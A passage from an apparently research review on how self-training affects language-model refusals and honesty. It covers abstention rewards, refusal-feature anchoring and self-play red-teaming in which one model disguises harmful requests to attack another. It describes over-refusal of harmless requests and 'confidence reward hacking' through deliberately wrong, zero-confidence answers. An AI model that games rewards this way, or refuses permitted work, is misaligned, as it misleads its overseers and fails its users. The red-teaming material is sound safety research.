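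Two rough comparisons across the studies suggest that self-made tasks do more harm than human-written ones, but neither is controlled. Qwen2.5-7B appears in both the Absolute Zero tests and the table above. After training on human-written mathematics problems, its harmful answers rose from 26.0% to 28.6% across all five of Cho and colleagues' sets. After Absolute Zero, its unsafe answers on HarmBench rose from 36.0% to 40.5%. The second increase is about two points larger, but this means very little because the tests are different.

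The gap is much wider for assistants. Refusal rates fell by 23 to 29 points in the three that Liu, Fu and Ho trained with EVOL-RL, while harmful answers from Cho and colleagues' assistants rose by at most 5.8 points on the 1,000-prompt set. But Liu, Fu and Ho's assistants were smaller, and Cho and colleagues stopped training early. The two measures also differ, because a model that stops refusing may still give an answer that wouldn't help anyone commit a crime.

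None of these studies ran the control that would settle the question, which is the same training on outside tasks with equally little safety content. Such a study would also need enough test prompts, since Xu and colleagues found that a refusal test with too few showed a ten-point drop when no drop had been established. Until someone runs this control, the strongest case is against leaving safety out of training, which human curators can do too. Self-generation may add to the damage, but the evidence doesn't yet show this.

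### Attempts to keep the refusals

The simplest remedy is to restore safety afterwards. Shao and colleagues gave the trained Absolute Zero version of Qwen2.5-7B a short round of preference training on 1,000 safety examples. Its rate of safe answers on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% for the original model. This recovered 13 of the 18 lost safe answers, a decent result for 1,000 examples, but they did not report how the model then treated harmless requests. The examples came from an existing safety dataset, so the process then relied on outside data.

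Liu, Fu and Ho tried to prevent the loss of refusals during training. They first added a penalty for harmful answers, using a separate model as the judge. Refusals fell less, but the gains in reasoning shrank.

Their other method works on the model's internal activity. They used transcoders, which break down the activity in a network's layers into many separate features, and found that between 1.2% and 1.8% of these features push the model towards refusing harmful requests. When they switched those features off in the Llama model, refusals fell from 96.2% to 48.7%, while interfering with the same number of random features had no consistent effect. They then penalized any drift in the refusal features from their original values during self-training. Refusals stayed above 95%, and the models improved at reasoning about as much as they did without the penalty. The method also worked on a model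 with nine billion parameters and in runs of up to 5,000 steps.

The result comes with a cost in over-refusal. In the tests that varied the strength of the penalty on the Llama model, refusals of harmful requests reached only about 90% at a strength of 0.5. At 0.8, they passed 95%, but the only assurance about 1,000 ordinary harmless requests is that the model refused fewer than 18% of them. If the true figure is anywhere near that, few people would put up with such an assistant. (For the main comparison, Liu, Fu and Ho give the strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, so its cost in over-refusal is uncertain.)

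Anchoring also can only preserve what the model already does. It may protect the plain refusals that self-training weakens, but it can't teach a model to recognize a disguised harmful request that it has always complied with. Learning this requires training on harmful requests, which one copy of the model could write to attack another.

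## Honesty about not knowing: reinforcement learning on questions that always have answers

Training can also make a model less willing to admit ignorance, and researchers have tested the effect of missing tasks more directly here than for harmful requests. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four models on human-written mathematics problems that all had answers. Afterwards, the models made up answers to nearly every unanswerable mathematics question. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, three of the four models learned to abstain.

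### Replacing a tenth of the problems

The problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 problems, many from competitions. Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of the problems unanswerable by deleting a necessary fact, blurring one, adding an impossible condition, asking about someone the problem never mentions, or removing the question. In one example, Nadine has 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones, and the model must find the total. In the unanswerable version, she has "more than 20" white pebbles.

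Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" in reply to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. The models trained for 200 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

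The models' average abstention rates on unanswerable questions started between 0 and 20%, and standard training lowered them further. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8%. The table shows how often each model abstained after standard training and after training with 10% unanswerable problems. SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens live, and SUM is the researchers' own test of 246 altered problems.

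| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 |

This experiment isolates the cause better than the studies of harmful requests do, because only a tenth of the problems changed while the models, reward rule and number of steps stayed the same. It also shows that a model can lose this kind of behaviour without writing its own tasks.

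The recovery is harder to interpret. Only the exact words "I don't know" counted, so a model that replied "not enough information" scored the same as one that made up a number. In addition, all 1,032 SelfAware questions were unanswerable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of them after training only on mathematics. This could mean that it had learned to recognize unanswerable questions in general, or that it now said "I don't know" to almost any factual question. Testing it on answerable factual questions as well would have shown which explanation was right.

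The models kept answering, at least in mathematics. The next table gives the percentage of answerable problems they got right after standard training and after training with the 10% mix.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90 → 88 | 70 → 70 | 25 → 23 | 24 → 22 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90 → 85 | 72 → 72 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 19 | 57 → 50 |
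| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83 → 79 | 43 → 40 | 11 → 9 | 17 → 19 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 80 → 80 | 70 → 70 | 23 → 22 | 17 → 17 | 57 → 47 |

Most of the losses are small. The largest are on AMC23, but that test has only 40 problems, so a drop of seven points is about three problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost the most there even though it had barely learned to abstain, so too much caution probably doesn't explain its drop. Accuracy fell further when the mix contained a larger share of unanswerable problems. When half were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%.

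Some of the "unanswerable" training problems did have answers. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 samples and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's versions correct, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's. The two reviewers agreed only moderately. At o3-mini's error rate, roughly 520 of the 4,000 altered problems in the 10% mix would be faulty. If a faulty problem was still answerable, a model received a reward of 0 for solving it and 1 for saying "I don't know".

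Under its instructions, o3-mini had to try solving each altered problem and alter it again if it succeeded. A problem that was merely too hard for o3-mini could therefore pass as unanswerable. Ouyang's *TreeCut* avoids this by representing a word problem as a tree of facts and removing one that the answer depends on, which guarantees that the problem is unanswerable. In the worst case, o3-mini made up answers to 44% of these unanswerable problems, which is another reason not to rely on its judgment of what is answerable.

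### The small model that barely learned

Song and colleagues report that abstention fell in every model on all three tests, so Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B must have abstained on some mathematics questions before training. The explanation that training can't reward a behaviour the model never tries therefore doesn't fit the data if "never" is taken literally. When unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set instead of 10%, the model's average abstention rate on the three tests reached about 90%.

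A weaker version is plausible, in which the model at first abstained too rarely for 10% of attempts being at unanswerable problems to be enough. Each step used 1,024 attempts, about 102 of them at unanswerable problems. If the model abstained on 1% of those, it earned about one reward per step for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same explanation for a failure on open-ended questions, where the starting model hardly ever said "I don't know".

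The balance of rewards may matter as well. Suppose a model can't yet tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones and solves 49% of the answerable ones, about this model's average on the tests. If 10% of the problems are unanswerable, always abstaining earns an average reward of 0.10 per problem and always answering earns 0.44, so training discourages abstention. At 30%, the averages are 0.30 and 0.34, so even a slight ability to tell the problems apart makes some abstention worthwhile. The larger models probably had enough of that ability to learn from the 10% mix.

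### Unanswerable or just very hard?

A curriculum of solvable tasks never rewards abstention, because the checker compares each reply with a known answer and "I don't know" never matches. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, while abstaining earns 0. Rejection sampling has the same bias, since it keeps lucky guesses and discards abstentions.

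Adding unanswerable questions without labelling them wouldn't help. A difficulty filter can't distinguish them from very hard questions, because the model fails every attempt at both. Filters that drop prompts the model always fails therefore remove both, as do proposer rules that give no reward for unsolved tasks.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies a question as outside the model's knowledge if 256 attempts all fail, though a pass rate of about 1% would still be consistent with that result. More attempts would narrow the uncertainty, but no number of failures can prove that the pass rate is zero.

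A model should keep trying very hard questions because it may later learn to solve them, but more attempts at an unanswerable question just produce more made-up answers. Developers who discard defective questions, such as the contradictory ones that LongZero's model wrote about long documents, may be losing good material for teaching abstention. Once someone labels such a question as unanswerable and the checker accepts "I don't know", it becomes an ordinary hard prompt. If a model abstained 2% of the time, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did on SUM, about 15% of groups of eight answers would include an abstention to reward.

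How easily developers can get a reliable label depends on why a question has no answer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) separates questions that break a formal rule, such as the rule against dividing by zero, from those that the available evidence doesn't settle and those with a false premise. Developers can verify labels for the first kind using the rules alone.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, used this kind of verification to build puzzles that provably have no solution. In a maze, for instance, their program blocks a junction that every route passes through. They also had a language model insert contradictions into competition mathematics problems. The models they trained could reply either that a problem was unsolvable or that it was beyond their abilities. Calling a problem unsolvable earned a reward of 1 if correct and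 −0.5 if wrong. The reward for saying a problem was beyond the model's abilities fell as the model's success rate on that problem rose.

The table shows the percentage of solvable problems solved and of unsolvable ones detected, before training and after 120 steps.

| Model and measure | Before | Solvable problems only | Both kinds, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B: solved | 15.9 | 39.6 | 40.1 |
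| Llama3-8B: detected | 34.6 | 4.1 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-4B: solved | 43.4 | 57.7 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-4B: detected | 38.8 | 62.6 | 81.5 |

Llama3-8B repeats the pattern that Song and colleagues found, but Qwen3-4B got better at detecting unsolvable problems after training only on solvable ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that models can't learn detection without unsolvable examples, but their own figures for Qwen3-4B contradict this. Puzzles may be a special case, because a model that searches a maze thoroughly enough to find every route will also detect when there is none.

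Penalizing false claims of unsolvability can backfire when the training data contains no unsolvable problems, because a model can then only lose reward by calling a problem unsolvable. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B detected 68.8% of unsolvable problems after training on solvable ones without the penalty, but only 4.2% after training with it.

Detection also depended heavily on the type of problem. After longer training, Qwen3-4B detected at least 89% of the unsolvable puzzles of each type, but only 40.4% of the contradictory competition problems. No program can check these competition problems the way it can check a maze, and they are closer to the questions people ask.

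### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also train models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong, even if the question has an answer. The usual method is a three-way reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. With pass rate p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it beats abstaining when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Wei and colleagues set the penalty λ to 1, which puts the threshold at 0.5. A penalty of 4.5 raises it to about 0.82. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes another method, Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty. A developer who wants more caution about medicine than about film trivia would therefore need two models.

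Wei and colleagues compared this with a two-way reward that treated abstentions as wrong answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Natural Questions (NQ), where the same model had to answer from memory. The table gives percentages of replies.

| Training | CRAG: correct | CRAG: abstains | CRAG: wrong | NQ: correct | NQ: abstains | NQ: wrong |
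|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 7.6 | 43.5 | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Two-way reward | 60.3 | 0.2 | 39.5 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | – | – | – | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

On CRAG, the three-way reward halved the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by about four points. The difference was greatest on a subset of questions that almost no method could answer. The untrained model abstained on 39.7% of those and the three-way model on 84.5%, while the two-way model never abstained and got 99.1% of them wrong. This is good evidence that the two-way model stopped abstaining because of its reward rule, not because abstaining is difficult.

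Wei and colleagues also tried giving a full point for abstaining on questions the model had failed 256 times. This worked slightly worse than the plain three-way reward, so identifying those questions in advance didn't help.

### When the model stops answering

The results on NQ show the opposite failure. Under the three-way reward, Llama abstained on more than half the questions and got fewer right than before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 83.0%, and its accuracy fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. Under the two-way reward, its accuracy rose to 37.0%, so it could have learned to answer many more questions than it did. Rewarding abstention can therefore make a model neglect hard questions, because the model stops producing the occasional right answers it would need to learn from.

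Gao and colleagues trace this to the start of training. When abstentions affect an update, the group most often contains only wrong answers and abstentions, and GRPO then favours the abstentions. If this continues until every reply in a group is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward and learning stops.

KARL rewards abstention only if no reply in the group is correct. If even one is correct, abstaining gets the same reward as a wrong answer. In KARL's first stage, part of the data uses the two-way reward so that the model first learns to answer what it can. On NQ, the trained model had higher accuracy and fewer wrong answers than the untrained model. But KARL treats a very hard question as unknown whenever no reply in the group happens to be correct, and it allows more guessing. In a group of eight where the other seven replies all attempt an answer, abstaining gets a higher average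 reward than answering only if the pass rate is below about 0.2.

Two other methods vary the abstention reward more gradually. In *TIAR* (2026), abstaining earns 1 when every attempt at a question fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), abstaining earns 1 − p and a wrong answer earns 0. These rules increase the difference in reward between good and bad decisions to abstain, but on their own they leave the threshold for abstaining at 0.5. The second method also lowers the reward if the model abstains too often across a batch.

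Small changes in the reward can have large effects. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* tested several abstention rewards on medical exam questions. Granite-3.3-2B never abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, but it abstained on 7% of the questions at −0.25 and on all of them at 0.3. At 0.3, Qwen-3-4B abstained on only 41.0%, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The method of checking answers also affects how often a model abstains. Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with exact string matching, which rejected many correct answers because of their wording, and the model ended up abstaining on about 96% of questions and getting essentially none right.

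Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model may not recover. Suppose it has a pass rate of 0.9 on 30% of questions and 0.2 on the rest, with λ = 1. Answering only the first group would give an average reward of 0.24 per question, compared with −0.18 for answering everything and 0 for answering nothing. If the questions share parameters, the many bad guesses make the model less likely to answer in general, including on questions it knows.

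The penalty for moving away from the starting model may not prevent this, though developers often expect it to. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect on the decision to answer, like the reward's, is multiplied by P(1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. This factor falls from 0.25 at P = 0.5 to about 0.01 at P = 0.01. Both effects therefore weaken as the model stops answering, while the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress. The proof applies to a simplified model, but in experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, ten steps of training were enough to stop the model answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually started answering again.

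A larger penalty for wrong answers also stops mattering once the model rarely answers. If a group of eight contains one answer and seven abstentions, GRPO gives the answer an advantage of about +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. The threshold for answering is then 0.5, even if the developers chose 0.82.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues recommend that the model always give an answer and its confidence in that answer, and that developers set the threshold for abstaining only when they release the model. In their experiments, this raised accuracy and the share of questions answered, and made the reported confidence more accurate. Developers could also use different thresholds for medicine and trivia without retraining the model.

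*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had introduced a suitable reward, called RLCR. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r is the reported confidence, the reward is

$$R=c-(r-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this score is lowest on average when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. A model with a pass rate of 0.7 therefore gets the highest average reward by reporting 0.7, and that reward is 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49.

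The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, the same model would lose 0.21 on average by trying to answer correctly and reporting its confidence honestly, but nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that some rewards combining accuracy and confidence also allow it. RLCR doesn't, because an honest model with probability p of being right earns p² on average, so it always gains by being right more often.

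Confidence rewards also let the model learn from questions it always fails. Three wrong answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 earn −0.81, −0.25 and −0.01, so comparing them trains the model to be less confident. This works whether the question is unanswerable or just very hard, but only if the filter doesn't discard it first.

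## Self-play aimed at safety: the hardest prompts and the cost in refusals

A model can also write harmful requests for itself to refuse, a kind of task that Absolute Zero leaves out. In experiments so far, this training has made models harder to attack, and in one comparison it worked better than training on a fixed set of attacks. These results suggest that self-generated curricula don't neglect safety by nature. The main drawback is that models can start refusing harmless requests, especially if the training contains no harmless requests that look like attacks.

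### One model attacks and defends

In Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in 2025, a single language model plays both attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from GDPO's) gives the latest results. Training starts from 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, making harmful requests look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious, and the defender replies. Each role reasons privately before it writes, so neither sees the other's plan.

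A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender earns one reward for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. If each reward is worth 1, the totals are as follows.

| Request | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | 0 |
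| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker is also rewarded for getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. A bonus for preserving the original intent stops the attacker from turning every request into a harmful one. If half the requests are harmful, a defender averages a reward of 1 by refusing everything, 0 by helping with everything, and 2 by always telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

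### What the guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a simplified game in which the defender scores −1 for a harmful reply, at least 0 for a safe reply and exactly 0 for a refusal. The guarantee applies at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

At equilibrium, the defender must reply safely to every prompt. If it gave a harmful reply to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's payoff at −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the equilibrium.

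"Safely" here means that the judge scores the reply as safe, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the judge misses. Training may also never reach an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but a language model samples its replies, so the same argument shows only that its average reward on each prompt is at least 0. If a useful safe reply earned 0.5, a defender that gave a harmful reply one time in ten would still meet this condition, with an average of 0.35 on that prompt.

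### Measured gains

The table shows percentages before and after training. WildJailbreak and HarmBench contain disguised harmful requests. The look-alikes are harmless WildJailbreak requests that resemble attacks.

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
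| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safeguards removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 22.1 | 99.2 → 80.6 |

These are large gains with only a small increase in refusals, except in the model that started without safeguards. They still fall far short of the guarantee. By the end of training, the defender avoided harmful replies to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts, yet Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful replies to almost half of the WildJailbreak attacks. Its attacker had evidently missed many of its weaknesses. Attacks spread over several messages remained especially effective, succeeding against Qwen2.5-7B in 40 of 50 cases (80%), compared with 44 (88%) before training.

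Liu and colleagues also trained a defender alone on fixed attacks, which is close to the control that the studies of Absolute Zero lacked. With Qwen2.5-14B, 50.5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against this defender, compared with 37.2% against the self-play model. Self-generated attacks therefore improved safety more than fixed ones, but the self-play model also refused slightly more harmless look-alikes. It answered 96.9% of them, compared with 98.8% for the defender trained on fixed attacks.

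The attacks stayed varied because the defender kept changing. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

Both models in that comparison also trained on ordinary conversations. Self-play without these conversations lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2%, but the model's score on a test of following ordinary instructions fell from 36.9 to 21.0, instead of rising to 38.1 as it did with them. Private reasoning also helped, at least for Llama-3.1-8B, which answered only 52.8% of look-alikes when trained without it.

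### Replaying past failures

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safety Self-Play, which adds a memory of past failures. One model again plays both attacker and defender, but the method starts from 5,000 harmful goals and no harmless requests. A judge scores each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). The defender's reward is (5 − score)/4, and the attacker's is 1 minus the defender's.

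If the defender's reward is below 0.5, the attack goes into a pool for later practice. A second pool stores goals for which the attacker failed to write an effective attack. The system chooses what to replay by the highest value of

$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on item i, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has replayed it, N is the size of the pool, and c is √2. The first term favours bad failures, and the second favours items the system has rarely replayed.

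The second term usually affects the score more. Because the judge's scores are whole numbers, every stored item has a reward of either 0 or 0.25, so the first term can differ by at most 0.25 between items. Each pool settled at about 80 items. At that size, an attack with a reward of 0.25 that the system has never replayed scores about 3.71, while an attack with a reward of 0 and nine replays scores about 1.94. The rule therefore mostly spreads practice evenly over the failures and uses severity to choose between attacks with similar replay counts.

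Unlike the filters that discard prompts the model always fails, this rule keeps an attack as long as it works. But the system removes an attack as soon as the defender's reward on it reaches 0.5, so one lucky safe reply ends the defender's practice on it. The system also doesn't store an attack when the reply has a score of 3, which earns exactly 0.5, although Wang and colleagues count such a reply as a successful attack in their tests.

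The table shows the average success rate over six kinds of attack, in percent, for three of the four models they trained.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Replay chosen at random | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| No replay | 5.1 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Separate models for attacker and defender | 6.2 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Before training, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded between 38.6% and 94.5% of the time, depending on the type of attack, so self-play without replay accounts for most of the improvement. Replay cut the remaining successful attacks by more than half on two models, but by only about a fifth on Mistral, where the priority rule itself made little difference.

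The trained models refused 24% to 25% of the safe requests in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. The four other defences in the comparison led to more refusals, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for the undefended models, so the effect of the training on over-refusal is unknown. Nothing in the reward discourages a model from refusing harmless requests. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 79.5% to 72.6% after training.

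### Can one model play both sides?

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, May 2026) raises two objections to Self-RedTeam. The first is that the guarantee also covers a useless defender that refuses every prompt. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no reply earns more than a refusal. The defender can't gain by answering, and the attacker can't push a refusing defender's reward below 0, so constant refusal is an equilibrium. An ideal defender that refuses harmful requests and helps with everything else can also be part of an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two.

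The critique is correct for the simplified game. The actual training discourages constant refusal, because half the starting requests are harmless and refusing them lowers the defender's reward. The July 2026 version of Self-RedTeam doesn't cite the critique, but an appendix addresses part of it by adding rules to the game that require the attacker to remain able to write harmless prompts and the defender not to refuse them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training can enforce these rules only approximately, through rewards, and that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

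The measurements don't show that training leads to constant refusal either. In La Malfa and colleagues' own tests, models trained with Self-RedTeam answered between 88.8% and 96.8% of the XSTest questions that sound unsafe but are harmless. That was 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points lower than before training.

Their second objection concerns the shared parameters. If $y_A$ is the attack, $y_D$ the reply and r the defender's reward, the combined update for the two roles is

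$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\bigl(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\bigr)\right]$$

A successful defence makes the reply more likely and the attack less likely, and a successful attack does the reverse. Both roles share the parameters θ, so improving one can disturb the other. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model ends up in a state they call self-consistency, in which its attacks are too weak to seriously test its defences.

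The formula alone doesn't establish this. Any attacker trained by reward drops attacks that fail and repeats those that work, even if it has its own parameters. Sharing parameters adds interference between the roles, but only experiments can show how much this interference matters.

Their remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains two adapters, one for each role. An adapter is a small set of added parameters, here about 1% to 3% of the model's size. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The "before" figures differ from those of Liu and colleagues because each team ran its own evaluation.

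| Model | Test | Before | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | WildJailbreak | 94.9 | 88.5 | 72.1 |
| | HarmBench | 24.1 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak | 89.7 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| | HarmBench | 23.4 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | 84.5 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
| | HarmBench | 11.9 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

Separate adapters did much better than Self-RedTeam on the smallest model, about equally well on the middle one and mostly worse on the largest. If shared parameters were the main weakness of self-play, separating the roles should have helped at every size. The two methods also differ in how much of the model they train, since Self-RedTeam retrains the whole model instead of using adapters.

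There is better evidence that sharing weakens the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues asked each trained attacker to disguise 100 harmful requests, then sent the disguised requests to the original, untrained model. Attackers with their own adapters succeeded 35% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 24% at 7 billion, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. But the stronger attacker didn't produce a clearly safer defender at 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues found that splitting the roles into two full models made their defender easier to attack, which also counts against separating the roles as a remedy.

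### Training on the prompts a model fails most

Self-play changes the attacks as the model learns, so the effect of prompt difficulty is hard to isolate. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) isolated it by fixing the set of attacks and varying which ones the model trained on.

They gave Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 replies to each request. Three judges voted on whether each reply was harmful, and a prompt's difficulty was the share of its replies judged harmful. They then applied rejection sampling to safety by keeping the prompts that had both safe and harmful replies and fine-tuning the model on one of its own safe replies to each.

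As in mathematics, the method drops the prompts that the model always fails, but there were only five of these for the larger model and eight for the smaller one. It also drops the prompts that the model never fails, which were about half of the 5,000. This left 2,388 prompts for training the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller one.

Most of these prompts weren't hard for the models. Only 115 drew harmful replies from the larger model at least 80% of the time, and even the hardest half of the pool included prompts that it handled safely about 90% of the time. The experiment is therefore mainly about occasional failures, which the corrections used in mathematics would mostly not address.

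Gupta and colleagues compared the hardest half of a pool of prompts with a random half of the same pool. In other runs, they alternated these prompts with an equal number of harmless look-alikes, each paired with a helpful reply from the model. A control run used only ordinary harmless prompts. The table gives percentages. Where a slash separates two results, the first is for look-alikes from WildJailbreak and the second is for look-alikes from WildGuardMix.

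| Model | Training prompts | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Look-alikes refused | Ordinary harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 11.5 | 22.4 / 20.2 | 4.5 |
| | Ordinary harmless | 12.8 | 32.4 / 28.4 | 4.7 |
| | Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 / 80.4 | 32.0 |
| | Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 / 74.3 | 35.7 |
| | Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 / 51.2 | 14.3 |
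| | Random half and look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 / 39.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 20.1 | 14.3 / 21.8 | 5.1 |
| | Ordinary harmless | 11.8 | 17.6 / 28.1 | 4.1 |
| | Hardest half | 1.1 | 90.0 / 94.1 | 55.1 |
| | Random half | 0.9 | 91.4 / 92.3 | 43.5 |
| | Hardest half and look-alikes | 3.4 | 66.2 / 72.5 | 19.0 |
| | Random half and look-alikes | 6.8 | 52.4 / 54.5 | 13.7 |

Training on attacks alone cut the attacks' success rate to between 1% and 3%, but the models then refused 74% to 94% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, compared with 14% to 22% before. They also refused about a third to a half of ordinary harmless requests, so few people would want to use them.

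The hardness of the prompts explains little of this, since the random half caused nearly as much over-refusal as the hardest half and protected the model almost as well. The over-refusal probably occurred because neither half contained disguised requests that the model should answer. Adding such requests lowered their refusal rate to between 30% and 51% on the larger model and between 52% and 72% on the smaller one. The attack success rate rose by two to six percentage points but stayed well below its starting level.

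Choosing the hardest prompts made a clearer difference once look-alikes were included. Compared with the random half, the hardest half lowered the success rate of attacks by 2.8 points on the larger model and 3.4 on the smaller. It also raised refusals of WildJailbreak look-alikes by 19.0 and 13.8 points. If attacks and look-alikes arrived equally often, there would be about seven extra refusals of harmless requests for each harmful reply prevented on the larger model, and four on the smaller. Look-alikes are probably far more common than attacks in ordinary use, which would raise those ratios. The extra refusals could still be justified if the harmful requests were dangerous enough.

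Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model learned finer distinctions from the random half because it included milder attacks. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference of a few points between the two halves is less certain than the large effect of adding look-alikes.

For prompts that the model always fails, they suggest having a stronger model write a safe reply for the original model to put into its own words. This resembles the reference solutions that helped with hard mathematics questions. It would matter more for a weaker model, or one facing better-disguised prompts, than for these two models.

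### Easy examples first

Developers can also change when hard examples appear in training. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) did this in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, using direct preference optimization on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt.

To measure difficulty, they have the untrained model write its own response, then use a program that turns text into numbers to compare its meaning with both responses in the pair. The margin is the similarity to the safe response minus the similarity to the unsafe one. If those similarities are 0.8 and 0.3, the margin is 0.5 and the pair is easy. A negative margin marks a hard pair. This measure is rougher than Gupta and colleagues' 64 judged replies because it relies on one response and its similarity to two others.

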